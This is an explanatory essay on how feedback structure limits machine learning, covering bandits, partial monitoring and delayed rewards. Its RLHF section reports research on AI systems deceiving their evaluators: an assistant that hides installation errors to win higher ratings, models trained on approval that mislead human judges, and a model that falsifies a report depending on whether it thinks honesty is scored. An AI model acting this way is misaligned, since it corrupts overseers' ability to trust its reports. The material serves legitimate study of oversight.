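# Where machine learning generalises: feedback structure and hidden information

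## What kinds of feedback and hidden information can a learning task have?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire a skill from data instead of following hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect messages that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and a learning algorithm adjusts the filter until its output mostly agrees with the sorting. The adjusted filter is a *model*, and the messages used to adjust it are its *training data*. The filter has to work on new mail, so the engineers hold back some of the sorted messages as *test data* and count the model's mistakes on those. A model *generalises* if it performs well on cases that were not in its training data.

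Some tasks are far easier to learn than others. Part of the difference comes from the algorithm and the size of the model, which engineers can improve. Another part comes from the task's *feedback structure*: how much a learner can find out about the results of its choices, how soon and how often it finds out, and how far other causes distort what it finds. A task may also have hidden information, meaning facts that affect what happens next but that the learner cannot observe.

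### When more data is enough

Spam filtering is a case of *supervised learning*. Each training example pairs an input (the message) with the right answer (spam or not), and the learner searches a set of candidate rules for one that gives the right answer as often as possible. This setting has a mathematical guarantee with a short derivation, and much of the difficulty in harder settings arises because one of its premises no longer holds.

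Suppose that training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. A rule's *true error* is the probability that it gets a fresh draw wrong, and its *training error* is the share of training examples it gets wrong. If the rule is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average over independent trials, like the share of heads in a run of coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the probability of the two errors differing by more than ε after m examples is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). But the learner picks its rule after seeing the data, and may pick one whose training error is low by chance, so the bound has to cover all the candidates at once. With N candidates, the probability that the two errors differ by more than ε for at least one of them is at most 2N·exp(−2mε²), which is N times the bound for a single rule.

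With 1,000 candidate rules and 2,442 examples, the chance that any rule's training error differs from its true error by more than five percentage points is below 1 per cent. A million candidates need only 3,823 examples for the same guarantee. Halving the five-point tolerance quadruples the number of examples needed. As the data grow, every candidate's training error approaches its true error, but these errors will all be large if no candidate fits the task.

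By the same formula, a large neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 64 bits, would need nearly nine trillion examples, but real networks generalise from far fewer. Why they do is a separate research subject, but the usual refinements to the formula still assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) traces that assumption from the mathematicians Glivenko and Cantelli, who showed that enough data from a distribution eventually reveals any of its parameters, through Vapnik and Chervonenkis to Valiant. The modern form is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "approximately" refers to the tolerance ε and "probably" to the small remaining risk of an unlucky sample.

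### What an open world breaks

In an *open-world setting*, the relevant situations, rules or goals are not all specified in advance. This most obviously threatens the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. The Future Learning Collective gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned from city streets and failed to recognise a tractor trailer crossing a country road. More data from city streets would have made the estimate of the system's error in cities more precise, but would not have revealed its error on country roads.

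The data may also not be independent, and the goal may change over time. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) orders learning problems by how many of the standard assumptions still hold. In the first case, the data are independent and come from a fixed distribution. In the second, they are still independent, but the distribution changes over time. In the third, each observation may depend on earlier ones. In the fourth, the future may depend on the learner's own predictions.

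One of Bai and colleagues' test problems shows how a changing distribution affects a learner. The input is a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The right answer is the number's sign for ten time steps, then the opposite sign for the next ten, and it keeps alternating this way. If a learner pools its data and ignores time, each input appears with both answers about equally often, so over a long run no fixed rule does better than chance, however many examples arrive. When they gave a small neural network the time as an extra input, encoded as a set of waves of different periods, its error fell to about the lowest possible after some 250 samples.

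A learner can therefore still learn a task that changes, provided that the change has a pattern and the learner can represent it. The second condition mattered when the same researchers encoded time as powers (t, t², t³ and so on). The network handled a task that drifted along a straight line but did poorly on the alternating one. No encoding of time would have helped with a change that had no precedent in the data.

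### Learning from one's own actions

In *reinforcement learning*, nobody gives the learner the right answers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which an agent picks an action, its environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and is often a neural network. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened at a step, and the agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. One complete attempt at the task is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. For example, a game of chess is an episode with a horizon of perhaps eighty moves, counting both sides. The best policy may pass up the largest immediate reward, as when a chess player gives up a piece to win the game.

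This loop affects the guarantee above. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) points out that the agent's actions shape the data it will see next, so those data are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution. A delivery robot that avoids an alley collects no evidence about it, and if the robot's policy changes, so does the mix of streets it learns from. Reinforcement learning is therefore at the far end of the range that Bai and colleagues describe, even when the environment never changes.

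### Partial, late, rare and confounded feedback

A learner has full feedback when it sees the reward of every available action, including those it did not take. Anything less is *partial* feedback. *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (2025) uses a simple task in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options that differ in three abstract features. In one version, the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, which is partial feedback. In another, it also sees the rewards the other options would have given.

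*Delayed* feedback arrives well after the action it concerns. In another version of the same task, the learner sees nothing for ten choices and then receives the sum of the ten rewards. This feedback is late, and it also doesn't show which choice earned what. If each reward were 0 or 1, a total of six would fit 210 different patterns of rewards. Delayed feedback can still show which choice earned each result. In the model of *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), each result is labelled with the decision it belongs to, so the learner can match them even when results arrive out of order.

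Feedback delay can also be measured in either steps or time. A chess program may make eighty moves before it gets a result, but this takes only a fraction of a second if it plays against itself. A lender makes a single decision and waits three years for the outcome. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on learning when results are slow to check, measures delay in steps of the environment. It treats verification time as a separate difficulty when it limits how much data can be collected.

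A *sparse reward* is zero or absent for almost everything the learner does. Suppose one chemical compound in 10,000 kills a certain bacterium. A laboratory may get each test result within the hour, so the feedback is not delayed, but after testing a hundred compounds there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them has worked. The failures provide some information, but very little about which compounds to test next.

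Feedback is *confounded* when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. For example, doctors tend to give a strong drug to their sickest patients. If the records leave out how sick each patient was, those who took the drug will have died more often, and a model trained on the records may wrongly estimate that the drug increases the risk of death. This can happen even when the feedback is prompt, plentiful and complete for every patient.

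### Hidden state and plain chance

These four faults all affect the feedback a learner gets after a choice, whereas *hidden state* is what the learner cannot see before it chooses. The wear on a bearing inside a sealed gearbox is hidden state, because it affects whether the machine will run tomorrow but the operator cannot look at it. The feedback may still be faultless, since a breakdown is hard to miss. Murphy distinguishes the state of the world from the observation that reaches the agent. When the observation leaves out part of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

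*Irreducible randomness* is uncertainty that learning can't remove, given a particular set of observations. Wear in a bearing is hidden, but noise or heat from the gearbox gives evidence of it. A player has no such evidence about the next roll of a fair die, so the best possible prediction is right one time in six. Learning can make the player's estimate of the odds exact, but it can't improve on them. What counts as irreducible depends on the instruments, since a failure that looks random to an operator with no sensors may be quite predictable to one with a microphone.

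### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists noticed these difficulties in human learning before engineers encountered them in software. In 2001 the decision researcher Robin Hogarth introduced the term *kind* for learning environments where feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgement it concerns, and *wicked* for those where feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

His best-known example comes from the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he went from patient to patient feeling tongues and predicting who would fall ill. His predictions were always right, but he was carrying the infection on his hands. Thomas reckoned that the physician spread typhoid more effectively than Typhoid Mary, a cook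 notorious as a carrier.

The case is instructive because his feedback looked so good. It was frequent, it came reasonably soon, and the patients he named really did have typhoid. It was not confounded in the sense above, because the examination itself caused the disease, rather than some third factor causing both. Another hundred patients would have seemed to confirm his theory, but washing his hands would have shown it was wrong within weeks.

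Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, recast the distinction as a comparison between the setting where a person learns and the setting where they apply the lesson. In their running example, a personnel manager learns from past recruits how well a test predicts job performance. The environment is kind if new applicants resemble the old ones and any errors in the test are random. It is wicked if the manager never sees how low scorers would have performed because the firm didn't hire them, if the best graduates have stopped applying and the manager hasn't noticed, or if recruits do well because the firm gives them excellent mentors. In the extreme case, the manager judges by something irrelevant, such as looks.

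Hogarth and colleagues note that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. Kind and wicked environments differ in the source of the error. Random error shrinks in the average as experience accumulates, but with a systematic mismatch, they write, "observing larger samples might not help". A changing environment can also be kind, since people learn the seasons from experience, much as the network with a clock learned its alternating task.

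This distinction is a useful first sort for human intuition but too coarse for studying machine learning, because "wicked" covers problems with different remedies. The low scorers whom the firm never hired are a case of partial feedback, and hiring a few of them would fill the gap. The change in the applicant pool is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and the manager could detect it by watching who applies. The mentors, like the physician's hands, alter the outcome being predicted. Hogarth and colleagues found that people judged probabilities quite accurately after experiencing simulated outcomes in a kind environment, so wickedness can be a fault in how a task is set up, which someone can change.

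### Four tasks compared

The table places four tasks by the properties set out above. The entries are judgements from how each task works, not measurements.

| | Chess | Short-range weather forecasting | Lending | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial feedback** | Only the line played gets a result, but a program can replay any position | No: the actual weather scores every possible forecast | Yes: rejected applicants leave no repayment record | Yes: directions not taken leave no result |
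| **Delay** | Until the end of the game; very short in self-play | Hours to days | Months to years | Years, sometimes decades |
| **Rarity** | One result per game, but games cost almost nothing | Plentiful, except for extreme events | Defaults are a minority of loans | A handful of clear successes in a career |
| **Confounding** | None in self-play | Negligible | Likely, if loan officers acted on impressions they did not record | Likely: strong groups pick promising topics and would do well anyway |
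| **Hidden state** | None on the board | The air between the instruments | The applicant's real finances and prospects | Whether the idea is true or workable |
| **Chance** | None in the rules | Tiny disturbances that grow | Illness, lost jobs | Accidents of experiment, funding and rivals |

Weather forecasting does well because forecasts don't change the weather. Forecasters can use tomorrow's rain to score any forecast they might have issued, as well as the one they did. This helps explain why Hogarth's own example of a kind domain, quoted in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is the meteorologist, who also knows a lot about how weather systems develop and has plenty of current data. By contrast, a lender that refuses an applicant loses the evidence that would show whether the refusal was a mistake, as with the manager's low scorers.

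Chess has two of the supposed faults, since each game gives only one result and it comes late, but machines still mastered it. The rules are exact and a program can check the result automatically, which makes chess a *verifiable task*, the kind on which many people expect AI to advance fastest. Machines can also play millions of games, which makes up for how little they can learn from each one. For a scientist choosing a research direction, results are far later and fewer, and she cannot go back and try a different choice. She will complete perhaps five or ten such projects, and the field will have changed between one and the next.

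The same fault can therefore affect the learner very differently in two tasks. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether unlimited data of the kind the task supplies would solve the problem. In chess it would, because the results of enough games will separate good policies from bad ones, and the difficulty is playing that many games. It would not help a lender who wants to know how often the applicants she rejected would have repaid. Suppose her approved applicants repay 95 per cent of the time. Those she rejected might have repaid 93 per cent of the time, or only 60, and her records would look the same in either case. Statisticians say that the rejected applicants' repayment rate is not *identifiable* from her records, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would not determine it.

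Each property in the table may therefore limit learning in principle or only make it harder. Which it does depends partly on what the learner is allowed to do. If the lender approves a few doubtful applicants at random, she gets a different kind of data, which includes the missing rate, but she loses money on defaults. The physician could have found his answer by washing his hands. Difficulty alone can also make learning impractical, as it may for the scientist, whose career will end long before her sample is big enough.

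## What can be learned when feedback shows only part of the outcome?

Learners with partial feedback can often get the missing information, as the lender could, but only by taking actions that may turn out worse. Theorists measure the loss as *regret*, how much worse a learner did in total than it would have done by sticking to the single choice that turned out best overall. If a shop's best advertisement would have earned £50,000 when used all year, and a program that tried several earned £48,000, the regret is £2,000.

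A learner eventually does about as well as the best fixed choice if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. When regret grows in proportion to T, that average does not shrink towards zero, and the learner keeps doing worse than the best fixed choice.

### Full and bandit feedback

The shop's program has *bandit feedback*, which is partial feedback in which a learner sees only the result of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler in front of a row of them learns only about the machine she plays.

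With either full or bandit feedback, the best regret that an algorithm can guarantee grows as the square root of the number of rounds, T, but it grows much faster with the number of actions, k, under bandit feedback. Regret is roughly √(T log k) with full feedback and √(kT) with bandit feedback, because a bandit learner has to divide its trials among the actions. Over a million rounds, going from ten actions to a thousand raises regret from about 1,500 to 2,600 with full feedback and from about 3,200 to 32,000 with bandit feedback, ignoring constants.

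A bandit learner sees the loss from its own action, but in many tasks the learner doesn't see even that. For example, a shop that sells a lamp for £20 doesn't find out that the customer would have paid £30.

### Partial monitoring

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) treats all these cases in one framework. A finite partial-monitoring game consists of two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The *loss matrix* gives the learner's loss for each action under each outcome, and the *feedback matrix* gives the signal the learner receives. In each round the learner picks a row, the environment picks a column, and the learner sees the corresponding entry in the feedback matrix but not the loss. The learner knows both tables from the start, so it only has to find out which outcomes occur.

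In a game with full feedback, every row of the feedback matrix has a different symbol in each column. In a bandit game, the feedback matrix is the same as the loss matrix. *Apple tasting* is one of the simplest games that give less feedback than these but more than none. A grower has to decide whether to sell each apple or taste it. Tasting shows whether the apple was good, but she can't sell it afterwards.

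| | Loss if good | Loss if rotten | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sell** | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| **Taste** | 1 | 0 | Whether it was good |

Suppose a seller counts a loss of 1 for each rotten apple she sells and each good apple she tastes. If 30 per cent of the apples are rotten, her average loss per apple is 0.3 if she sells them all and 0.7 if she tastes them all. She doesn't know the percentage, and she can't learn it by selling. Lending has the same structure, because a lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only by approving the loan.

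Suppose that one of the two actions is better by δ per apple on average. Because outcomes vary randomly, she must taste about 1/δ² apples to detect a difference of that size. She loses at most δ per tasting compared with the better action, or about 1/δ in total. That total grows as δ shrinks, but a wrong choice then does less harm, losing at most δT over T apples. The two losses are equal when δ is 1/√T, which is the worst case and gives a regret of about √T. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives the same rate for the game.

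Suppose a spam filter gets feedback on a decision only if it requests a paid human check of the message, and each check costs as much as a mistake.

| | Loss if spam | Loss if ordinary | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block** | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| **Deliver** | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| **Pay for a check** | 1 | 1 | Which it was |

The grower lost little by gathering information when the options were close, but each of the filter's checks adds 1 to the loss even if blocking and delivering are almost equally good. After n checks, the estimated share of spam is accurate to within about 1/√n, and an error of that size can add about T/√n to the loss over the whole run. The total is n + T/√n, which is lowest when n is around T^(2/3). For a million messages, that means about 10,000 checks and an expected further loss of about 10,000 from wrong choices.

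If a check adds at most half the loss of a mistake, then checking is one of the best actions when spam and ordinary mail are evenly mixed, since guessing would add half a mistake on average. The filter can then get its information with little added regret, and its total regret drops to the order of √T.

### The four classes of game

Bartók and colleagues proved that the two examples represent two of only four classes. The class depends on whether the learner can estimate the difference in loss between two actions from the signals it receives. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (2024) states this condition in terms of weights. The learner assigns a weight to every signal of every action, and for every outcome, the weights of the signals that outcome would produce must add up to the loss difference under that outcome.

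We can write the loss difference as a list with one entry per outcome, and each signal as a list with a 1 for every outcome that produces it and a 0 for the others. The weights exist if the loss difference is a weighted sum of the signal lists or, in linear algebra terms, if it lies in their *span*. For tasting minus selling, the loss difference is (1, −1). Tasting gives the signals "good", which is (1, 0), and "rotten", which is (0, 1), so the weights are 1 and −1.

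A game is *globally observable* if such weights exist for every pair of actions, using signals from any action in the game. Two actions are neighbours if the outcome mixes for which one is best border those for which the other is best. A game is *locally observable* if such weights exist for every pair of neighbours, using only signals from those two actions or from others that are equally good all along the border. Apple tasting is locally observable. The spam filter is globally but not locally observable, because blocking and delivering give no information and the check, which counts as a full mistake, is never a best action.

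The theorem then gives the regret that the best algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivial** | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | 0 |
| **Easy** | Locally observable | √T | About 1,000 |
| **Hard** | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | About 10,000 |
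| **Hopeless** | Not globally observable | T | About 1,000,000 |

In an easy game, average regret per round falls to 0.001 after a million rounds. In a hard game this takes a billion rounds, and in a hopeless game it never happens. No finite game has regret that grows at a rate between these classes, such as T^0.6 or T^0.8.

Price-setting belongs to the hard class, at least if the seller counts a missed sale as a fixed loss and a completed sale as a loss of any extra amount the customer would have paid. To compare a price of £1 with a price of £3, the seller needs to know how many customers would have paid £2 but not £3. The seller can find this out only by sometimes charging £2, even if £2 is a bad price.

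Bartók and colleagues also give a small hopeless game with six outcomes. For outcomes 1 to 6 in order, the first action's loss is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and the second's is 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. Either action shows the learner which outcome occurred, except that outcomes 5 and 6 look the same. Suppose that outcome 1 occurs 45 per cent of the time and the learner sees "5 or 6" the other 55 per cent. If those are all fives, the first action is better by 0.6 per round; if they are all sixes, the second is better by 0.5. Although the feedback is prompt and nearly complete, it is identical in these two cases, so whatever the learner does, it falls behind the better action at a steady rate in at least one of them.

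The theorem is a limited guide to practice because it describes the worst case and leaves out constants. Bartók and colleagues show that regret in an easy game grows only as the logarithm of T if outcomes come from one fixed distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that earlier bounds contained constants that could be arbitrarily large, even for games with few actions and outcomes, so an easy game could be harder in practice than a hard one. The original proof also left a gap for adversarially chosen outcomes in games with duplicate or borderline actions, which *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) closed.

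Doing as well as the best *fixed* action is also a low standard, since a useful spam filter blocks some messages and delivers others. The learner in *Apple Tasting* (2023) instead sees a description of each case before acting and is compared with the best rule in a given set. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same √T, T^(2/3) and T rates in games where losses are linear functions of an unknown quantity. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) extends the framework to learners that use flexible models of the input, but assumes global observability. A more powerful model can use the signals better, but it can't recover a distinction that they don't contain.

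### When the feedback comes from a person

A learner in a partial-monitoring game knows the loss matrix, so it could work out its loss if it saw the outcome. Nobody can write down such a matrix for most of what people want from an AI assistant. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is an attempt to learn the losses from people's judgements. People rate or compare samples of a model's output, and engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the first model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. Developers have used RLHF and its variants on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and many other systems.

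The usual theory assumes that people choose randomly between two courses of events, s and s′, but favour the better one. If their true values are G(s) and G(s′), a person picks s with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))), where β measures how consistently people choose. With β = 1, people choose an option that is better by one point 73 per cent of the time, so a learner that observes a 73 per cent preference can infer a one-point advantage. If people see everything that happened, a learner with unlimited comparisons can recover everything about G except a constant added to every value, which does not affect which policy is best.

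Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that proviso. Their evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about what happened. Each row of a matrix B gives the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to the possible courses of events after one observation. The evaluator rates an observation by its expected value under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as judgements of what actually happened, so it trains the model to produce observations that look good.

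### An evaluator who sees only the log

In one example, an AI assistant installs a driver for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10, but a failed attempt loses 5. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. If the attempt then fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the driver. This hidden failure loses 6 points because it is worse for the user than a visible one.

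Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it hides a failure. The evaluator rates that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and rates a visible failure at −4. Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 to the user on average, but the evaluator's average rating is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The first two columns of figures below compare the assistant's options in this case. The last two do the same when installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure.

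| | True value, likely success | Average rating | True value, unlikely success | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Install with errors shown** | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| **Install with errors hidden** | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| **Stop after the driver** | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first case RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors, although the user would be better off if it showed them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, which means that the learned policy gets higher ratings than the truly best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything, and training selects the behaviour because it scores well.

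In the second case the assistant should stop, but stopping looks suspicious to the evaluator. RLHF teaches it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure gets a better rating than stopping. This is *overjustification*, in which the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it but lowers its own true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

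More suspicion would fix only the first case. Once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, silence rates below −4 and the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors. In the second case, the ratings never favour stopping, however suspicious the evaluator is. More suspicion only moves the assistant from hiding its errors to making a pointless attempt in full view.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers an inferior policy to the truly best one. A policy's average rating equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If the learned policy has a higher rating but a lower true value than the best one, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side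 Partially Observable Games* (2026) likewise concludes that an inferior policy wins only if the evaluation error in its favour outweighs what it loses in true value. In the example, hiding errors lowers true value by 0.5 and raises overestimation by 1.5.

These results assume that the evaluator's beliefs don't adjust to the policy. If evaluators knew exactly which policy they were rating and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, their average ratings would be correct even if they saw nothing. Real evaluators know less and reason less well than that, and Lang and colleagues consider even their own model of evaluators optimistic.

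### What remains ambiguous

Ordinary RLHF misinterprets the ratings. A learner that knew the belief matrix B could correct for this, but might still be unable to work out what the evaluator wants. Ratings depend on G only through the product of B and G, so changing G has no effect on the ratings if the product stays the same. Lang and colleagues define the *ambiguity* as the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce.

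A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely. Her ratings then depend only on the average of their values. The true value of each is 11, but she would make the same choices if success were worth 1 with the messages on and 21 with them off. A learner that settled on those values would conclude that she likes having error messages switched off, and further comparisons of logs would never correct it. The span condition of partial monitoring applies here too. A difference in value is identifiable only if it can be written as a weighted sum of expected values under the evaluator's beliefs.

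Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators whose beliefs the learner knew. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four test cases, while the corrected version found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the installation with even odds and 50 per cent suspicion, the assistant kept hiding errors. Their theory also did not determine the answer in one of the three successes, which they attributed to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what she values.

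### Misled evaluators in an experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained on approval would mislead real people. They trained models with about seven billion parameters, small for the time, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public chat site. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked code with a few simple tests.

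Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 computing students were then paid to judge answers from before and after the training, without being told which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, and students had ten minutes for each program. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training.

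| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, specific reward model** | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Questions, general reward model** | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programs** | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed with training. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. These programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

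Many researchers cited the study as evidence that standard RLHF has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the study's code and found that it had cut each passage in the question task to under 500 tokens during training. They used a language model as a judge, and it rated 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable from the shortened passages. The reward model's input did not include the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and it is unsurprising that it only became more convincing. When they reran the version with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

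The rerun covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When the critics restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original pattern. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, members of the original team argue that the design is realistic because many companies shorten their inputs and people with little time can't check a long source either.

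The question task therefore shows what happens when neither the model nor its judge can see what makes an answer right. Lang and colleagues' assistant is in a better position because it sees everything. The task doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is more reliable, although about a third of those prompts were also cut. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of that result, and they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

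*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested how a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. It compared an early and a late copy from the reinforcement learning of models in the line of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. Different beliefs about what the grader rewards had little effect on how often the early copy lied, but a large effect on how often the late copy did. A model like this might behave honestly while it believes honesty is scored, and stop when it concludes that nobody is checking. The comparison covers one family of models and two tasks.

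### Remedies and what they assume

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback in light of what the evaluator believes the AI did. They recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The viewers sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If the learning algorithm took into account that these viewers believed they were seeing a grasp, it could reward grasping instead of hovering.

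Beliefs about entire courses of events are unrealistically detailed, so Lang and Forré describe events by *features*, such as "the hand holds the ball". Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and her rating is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. If the learner knows how strong these beliefs are, each rating gives it a linear equation for the unknown values, and enough varied ratings determine them. Without that variety, some values can't be separated. If people believed the ball was held exactly when they believed the hand was near it, their ratings would reveal only the combined value of the two features.

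Nobody has a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré propose replacing the exact list with a richer one, from which people's features can be computed as weighted sums. They suggest taking this richer list from the internal representations of a large neural network. This assumes that value is a weighted sum of features, and that the network represents what people care about in a form that allows this computation. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

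Evaluators' beliefs about an agent can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A belief model fitted to one group of evaluators may therefore fail for another group, or for the same group if their impression of the agent changes. The finding also suggests an easier remedy, telling evaluators what to assume, but this works only if the people instructing them know what the agent can do.

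Another approach is to look for deception inside the model. One detector that reads a network's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, it did little better than guessing. Such detectors rely on the assumption that misleading output leaves the same internal traces however the model came to produce it.

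Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the AI about what they couldn't see. This requires a way to get truthful answers, which they considered an unsolved problem in 2024. A more conventional option is to combine many quick judgements based on a partial view with a few more laborious ones based on a full view. In the installation example, someone could occasionally inspect the computer itself. Like the paid checks on the spam filter, these inspections would reveal what the ordinary signals leave out. But this option depends on evaluators being able to judge correctly once they have a full view, and someone who reads every line of an attempted proof may still be unable to tell whether it is right.

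## What do late and rare rewards cost a learner?

Even an accurate evaluator may have to judge long after the work is done, and may see little worth rewarding. Late and rare rewards cause three separate problems for a learner: it has to wait for feedback, work out which action caused a result (*credit assignment*), and find any reward at all.

### Waiting for results

Suppose a shop's program picks an advertisement for each customer and learns whether the customer bought anything only after d more customers have come through. This delay does little harm if customers' tastes stay the same. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* shows why with an algorithm that stores the results for each advertisement in a separate queue and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm, designed for prompt feedback, to select advertisements. When the bandit algorithm selects an advertisement, it gets a stored result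 from that queue if there is one. Otherwise the program keeps showing that advertisement until a result for it arrives.

Old and new results come from the same distribution, so the inner algorithm learns just as it would without the delay. The only extra loss comes from trials whose results are still outstanding. If the worse of two advertisements sells 0.1 fewer items per customer, and at most 90 results are outstanding at once, the delay reduces sales by at most nine on average, however many customers the program serves.

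Delay can do much more damage in the *adversarial* setting, where outcomes follow no fixed distribution and a guarantee has to hold for any sequence of them. If a learner with full feedback sees each result d rounds late, and outcomes stay constant for blocks of d + 1 rounds but change unpredictably between blocks, each block ends before the learner sees its first result. Over T rounds, the learner effectively makes only T/(d + 1) separate decisions, each of which counts d + 1 times. If regret would normally be about √T, it is now about (d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)T). A delay of 99 rounds therefore multiplies regret by ten.

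These blocks slow bandit learners less because they can try several actions within one block and learn something different from each. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) proved in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* that the best guarantee for k actions is about √((k + d)T), where the delay d is added to the number of actions instead of multiplying it. The table shows the effect over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

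| Adversarial outcomes | Regret without delay | Regret with a delay of 99 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Full feedback** | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Bandit feedback, 10 actions** | 3,200 | 10,400 |
| **Bandit feedback, 1,000 actions** | 31,600 | 33,200 |

A learner with a thousand actions to try is already so slow that the delay hardly matters. For delays of varying length, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best adversarial rate as √(kT) + √D, where k is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the delays. This formula gives the same rate whether every result is 99 rounds late or one in a hundred is 9,900 rounds late and the rest are on time.

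### When conditions change before the results arrive

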